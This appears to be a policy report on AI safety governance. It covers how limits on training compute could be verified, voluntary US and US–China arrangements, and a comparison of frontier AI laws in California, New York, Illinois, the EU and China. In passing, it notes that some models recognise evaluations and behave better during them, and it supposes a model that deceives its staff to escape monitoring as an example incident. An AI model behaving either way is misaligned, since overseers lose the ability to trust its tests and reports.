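AI training leaves no such trace in the air, but satellites can spot large data centres, and power companies know how much electricity they use. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts.

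That is only 4 per cent of the electricity a one-gigawatt site uses, so an observer outside the fence could not tell the training run from chips answering customers' questions. Newer chips need less power for the same work. A limit of 10^25 operations would be even harder to police from outside, because a run of that size would need only about 4 megawatts under the same assumptions.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance with such agreements. Some, such as satellite images, customs records and tips from employees, need no cooperation. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or developers, and the rest rely on features of the chips, such as a way to report their location. Each method can miss something, so the aim is to combine them and force a cheat to evade several at once.

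Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a more precise method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from Google DeepMind:

1. Chips occasionally save a signed fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors pick some chips and repeat short stretches of the training. If the result does not match the fingerprints, the record is false.
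4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large unmonitored stock.

Inspectors could use the method to learn how a developer had used its chips, in principle without the data or model leaving the developer's premises. But it needs security features that a government with physical control of the chips cannot defeat, and millions of chips already in use lack them. It also measures the amount of computing, which Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests is only a rough guide to a model's ability.

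An inspector can easily read a company's safety framework, but needs access to the model to repeat a test for dangerous abilities. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw those abilities out, and some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Governments could therefore verify a limit on computing power more objectively than a promise that a model is safe, although they ultimately want to know whether the model is safe.

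### Where governments stood in December 2026

The main international and American initiatives on AI safety were voluntary, except for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force.

| Initiative | Stage | Whom it binds | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accord with companies | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody in law; six companies made promises | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees |
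| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Two governments, by political commitment | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | British plan for the 2027 G20 | Nobody yet | Independent checks, not yet designed |
| China's proposed AI cooperation organisation | Proposed July 2025 | The proposal binds nobody | None in the proposal |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Created August 2025 | No duties on states or companies | Panel reports on the science, not on compliance |

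The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the American accord with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

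The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

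Shipping has a similar arrangement with an extra safeguard. Shipowners pay private classification societies to survey their ships, but port inspectors in other countries can board and detain those ships. The accord has no equivalent inspectors, so a Chinese or European official who doubted an auditor's report could not test it. The accord therefore does little to reassure other governments.

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both published nearly the same wording, with the next talks due in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that Washington also wanted to exchange norms for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). These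 are mostly coordination problems. A hotline requires little sacrifice and is useful to each side as long as the other answers, which may explain why two governments that will not discuss slowing down AI development could agree on one.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a harder subject, which is what developers must do before they release a system. Testing before release falls between the two rules in the invented example. It takes some time but is much less of a burden than a cap on capability, and each country gets a good part of the benefit at home.

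China's own proposals are broader. In July 2025 it published an action plan that called for risk testing, shared information on threats and a widely accepted safety framework, and it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The plan also stresses access to AI for developing countries, which resembles the role of the ozone fund. The plan sets no limits that a state could break, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. In November 2026 a senior Chinese official said that members of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, had reached consensus on safe AI use (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*).

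On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Xi has also said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), so the principle may not be the main obstacle. Either Washington or Beijing could weaken the checks because the G20 works by consensus. Its statements do not bind members in law, so a member that later ignored them would face embarrassment but no penalty. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should wait for international principles, which leaves Britain without a law of its own to offer as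 a model in the meantime.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on risks and opportunities. Its mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

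A panel without powers can still affect what states think they gain from a rule. Ozone negotiators relied on shared scientific assessments when they tightened the cuts. A two-thirds vote could then bind every member to faster cuts in chemicals already controlled, without new ratifications. If the UN panel persuaded governments that the chance of an AI disaster was high, some would find a limit worth adopting for their own sake. But the panel will struggle to persuade them if developers keep the relevant evidence private.

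## Which AI safety rules are converging and which are not

Governments have not agreed to limit AI development, but several legislatures have imposed less demanding duties on AI developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same text. The EU imposes similar duties in different words, while China wrote its most similar rules mainly to address other dangers.

### Five sets of rules side by side

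| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of generative AI services to the public, whatever the computing used |
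| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Full version goes to the Commission, with a public summary where needed | None required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | Prompt reports of illegal content |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the code expects outside evaluators for most models | No, but many providers file a security assessment before launch |
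| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and fines under other laws |

The EU column combines the AI Act with its voluntary code of practice, and the Chinese column covers the 2023 measures on generative AI. The Illinois penalties come from the version of the bill that the state Senate first passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly. All three states also call for a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

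Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds for danger, but it breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. A cautious developer therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

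The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

China's rules overlap least with the others. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the United States and China all sort AI by risk and rely on transparency, and that their rules on labelling AI-generated content are particularly close. But these labels protect people from deception; they don't stop a model from helping to make a weapon. China's security assessment is closer to a safety test, although it largely covers what content a service may produce, including on politics. It also applies only to services offered to the public, whereas California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal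 use.

### How one text reached three states

The American text, California's Senate Bill 53, was based on a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. No uniform law body drafted it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions that the bill's supporters made to opponents, mostly business associations. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped outside audits, which would not have started until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow.

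New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text. She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on most of California's wording plus a few provisions from the original. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she criticised the original for lacking "adequate specificity". She signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

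New York's copying extended to the legislative findings. California's law declares that California is "leading the world" in AI and that AI may improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the same claim of leadership for New York and repeats the claim about wildfires.

New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California and created an office in its financial regulator to run the law. Large developers must pay for the office, which can make new reporting rules without a vote in the legislature. New York left out California's protection for staff who raise safety concerns, because Bores's office thought state labour law already covered most of it.

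Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, just over nine months after California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions and the ten matters, then adds the yearly audit that California had dropped. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

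Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to one rule or three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The definitions support the first view, but the procedures support the second. Suppose staff find strong signs on 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived them to escape monitoring, and confirm it on 10 March. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it must report to both by 4 March. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so its deadline could be 16 March or 25 March. A developer can meet all three deadlines by sending three reports by 4 March, so the patchwork adds some paperwork but little else.

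The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) goes further and says the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", with California covering transparency, New York incident reports and Illinois audits. The texts do not show this division. California already required incident reports, and all three laws require frameworks. New York's legislature also first passed a different law and changed it only when the governor insisted.

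The sequence shows how a first adopter makes adoption easier for the next. By 2026 New York and Illinois could use a text that had survived industry opposition and that developers were already complying with in California. Matching that text gave the other states little extra safety, because a company's safety framework covers a model wherever the company sells it, but it let them enforce the duties themselves and add to them.

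Three states are a small sample. All had Democratic governors, and the sample includes only states that enacted frontier laws. American legislatures considered over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, covered companies that use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing, which is closer to the EU's high-risk rules. Bowen and Lölfing report in *Patchwork vs Framework* that Colorado's legislature voted in May 2026 to replace the act with a much narrower one. The act's duties fell on employers, lenders and many other firms, while the frontier laws bind a handful of developers, most of which had already written frameworks.

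### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, so it seems to have affected broad laws more than laws on frontier models.

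The threat may even have encouraged common wording. Before Hochul signed, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that alignment between New York and California could strengthen both laws against a federal challenge. Alignment makes little legal difference, since Congress can override identical statutes as easily as different ones, but it weakens the political complaint that developers face different rules in every state. Hochul's memorandum gave clarity as her reason, however, so the threat's effect on her decision is uncertain.

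The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a draft for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists duties in the draft that resemble those in state rules, including transparency, incident reports and protection for staff who report dangers. A federal centre would license independent organisations to check the large developers. In return, the draft would restrict state AI rules for three years.

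The draft containing that trade drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which also called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted it would leave committee. The Rotterdam Rules also gained opponents as they grew to cover more subjects, and this draft extends to the workforce, education and cybersecurity.

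In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, possibly including part of the California law that the company had supported. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

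Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The federal government had instead obtained the voluntary accord with six companies.

The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal incident rule instead of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime also requires comparable audits. These clauses matter if Congress sets a standard and leaves state law in force. If Congress expressly overrides state law, the Illinois condition will not preserve its audit requirement.

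### Is the United States moving towards the EU?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws make American regulation more like the EU's AI Act, and that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would go further. Both the draft and the Act define the products they cover, require a safety check before sale and require reports when something goes wrong. The Center adds that the American check would be stricter, because the draft requires an outside assessor while the EU often lets a manufacturer declare that its own product conforms.

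Bowen and Lölfing see a deeper difference in that the EU's risk tiers are "gates on market access", while the American ones only trigger enforcement once a system is on the market.

Both arguments rest mainly on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, which must pass a check before release. General-purpose models face no such check. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for approval. Bowen and Lölfing's distinction is therefore weak for frontier models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's comparison is also weak, since the Center acknowledges that general-purpose models do not fit the product category.

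California and the EU have come closer on rules for frontier models. Both expect developers to write down how they will find and reduce severe risks, to guard their models against theft and to report serious incidents. The similarity probably comes more from existing industry practice than from either side copying the other. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and the EU's code largely describes the same practices. The Hague Rules also began with terms that the shipping industry already used.

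Under the law, complying with one of the two legal systems almost never counts as complying with the other. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer comply by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code, but the act that Pritzker signed recognises only federal law. A developer can still use one set of tests for both systems, but neither regulator has to accept the other's conclusion. The two sides' rules on high-risk AI systems have diverged since Colorado scaled back its own, although the EU has also postponed its duties.

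### Six kinds of rule, rated

The table below rates six kinds of rule on six conditions drawn from the trade treaties and other rules described earlier. The ratings are this report's own inferences. "Helps" means the condition favours convergence between countries, and "hinders" means it works against convergence.

| Rule | Gain from others' adoption | Who pays | Existing rival rule | One product for all markets | Ease of checking | Ease of updating | Outlook |
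|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Converging |
| Incident reports | Mixed | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders | Helps | Converging in outline |
| Outside audits | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Open |
| Computing thresholds | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders | Split between two numbers |
| Government testing before release | Helps | Mixed | Hinders | Helps | Hinders | Helps | Possible among allies |
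| Binding limits on development | Hinders | Hinders | Helps | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Unlikely |

Some conditions matter more than others. A rule that costs a powerful country a great deal can fail even if it does well on all the other conditions, as the carbon charge on ships has so far.

The duty to publish a safety framework adds little work for leading developers, since they already had frameworks and one document can serve every market. Existing rules hardly conflict, because a developer can publish one version and send the Commission a longer one. Companies review the documents every year, so legislatures don't have to update the details. Outsiders can see that a framework exists but not whether staff follow it. A country gains only a little when others adopt the same duty, and the main benefit is that documents in a common format are easier to compare. The outlook for convergence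 would worsen if legislatures began to prescribe the danger thresholds themselves, since one document might then have to meet conflicting demands.

**Incident reports.** Reports take little work to file, and regulators can change a form or a deadline fairly easily. Regulators could learn a lot from one another's reports, because the same model runs in many countries. But California and Illinois name the bodies that may receive a report, and neither list includes regulators from other states or countries. New York's office, however, may send reports to other governmental entities. The EU has a competing, broader definition of an incident, and a developer can limit each report to what the receiving authority's law requires. Outsiders also cannot see an incident that a developer hides. If California's first yearly summaries contain almost no reports, other legislatures will have less reason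 to copy the reporting duty.

**Outside audits.** One audit could satisfy several regulators, much as one headlamp test does under the vehicle agreement, and it would cover the company's practices everywhere. Developers pay for the audits, and audits were dropped from California's bill because businesses opposed them. Illinois lets a developer pick any competent auditor without financial ties to it, the House draft would license auditors, and Anthropic's bill would not. None of these designs has had time to become entrenched. The hardest problem is judging an auditor's work. Illinois asks for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist in accounting but are largely missing in frontier AI safety. A profession could write and revise such standards without new laws, but nobody is in charge of doing so yet. Convergence would become much more likely if a second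 jurisdiction accepted Illinois audit reports in place of its own check.

**Computing thresholds.** The three states and South Korea use 10^26 operations, and the EU uses 10^25. A common threshold would save developers little, because they can count their operations once and compare the total with each law. Developers between the two figures would face fewer rules if the EU raised its threshold and more if the American one were lowered, so either change would have opponents. Developers caught by the lower threshold may apply the same precautions everywhere, but they don't have to. Computing is easier to measure than safety, although outsiders have misjudged how much Anthropic used. Any fixed number also becomes outdated quickly, and the EU and the states revise theirs by separate procedures. The difference seems likely to persist unless the Commission raises its threshold to 10^26.

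**Government testing before release** could spread across countries, but existing practice and secrecy are obstacles. A developer normally has only one model to test, so countries that trusted one another's tests could avoid repeating them. Institutes can also change a test without asking a legislature. Testing delays developers, but the country that tests keeps part of the safety benefit. Existing practice differs, however. China's checks before launch concentrate on content. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Secrecy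 is an obstacle because a foreign government can't rely on tests whose methods and results it never sees. The outlook would improve if two national institutes agreed to accept each other's results for a major release, at least between those two countries.

**Binding limits on development.** Like the ban on dumping oil, a limit burdens the country that adopts it but benefits everyone. Developers could also move training abroad, compliance is hard to check, and a limit defined by the number of computing operations would soon need revising. The one advantage is that there is no rival rule to replace, which also helped the drafters of the Warsaw Convention on air transport. Even a mild version has proved difficult, as New York dropped its ban on releasing models that the developer itself thought unreasonably dangerous. The rating would change if the United States and China let inspectors check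 each other's large training runs, or if new evidence convinced either government that a disaster was likely enough to make a limit in its own interest.

### The case for variety

Convergence is only good if the shared rule is good, and three American states already share a mistake in their frontier AI laws. California's legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. New York and Illinois copied the clause. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model, none of the three laws would require a report until someone was hurt. The EU's code does cover such thefts, and if the three states had drafted separately, one of them might have covered them too.

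A mistake is also harder to correct once several jurisdictions have adopted it. The 10^26 compute threshold, now in three state laws and a Korean decree, could stay in force after it stops being useful, as the £100 liability cap in the Hague Rules did.

The other argument for variety is that legislatures can learn from one another's results. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, New York gives them three, and only Illinois will require audits. After a few years, legislators elsewhere could compare the outcomes before choosing their own rules.

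The argument for letting states experiment is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the three laws regulate the same few companies. If developers send every report within 72 hours to satisfy New York, no one will learn what California's 15-day deadline does. If every large developer undergoes the Illinois audit, there will be no unaudited group to compare them with. State experiments work best when people in different states live under different rules, as they do with speed limits.

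The states can still learn from differences between their regulators. The same incident report will go to an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Each has different staff and powers, and each must publish a yearly summary. New York's and Illinois's summaries will also include any recommended changes to the law. A common report format would help the states learn by making the regulators easier to compare.

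Differences between state laws also carry a political risk, because each new one supports the case for a federal override, and a weak federal law could end the states' experiments.

New York may be the first to correct the text it borrowed, because its office can require additional reports by regulation. The office could probably ask developers to report stolen models even when nobody has been hurt. In California and Illinois, the legislatures would have to amend the definition.
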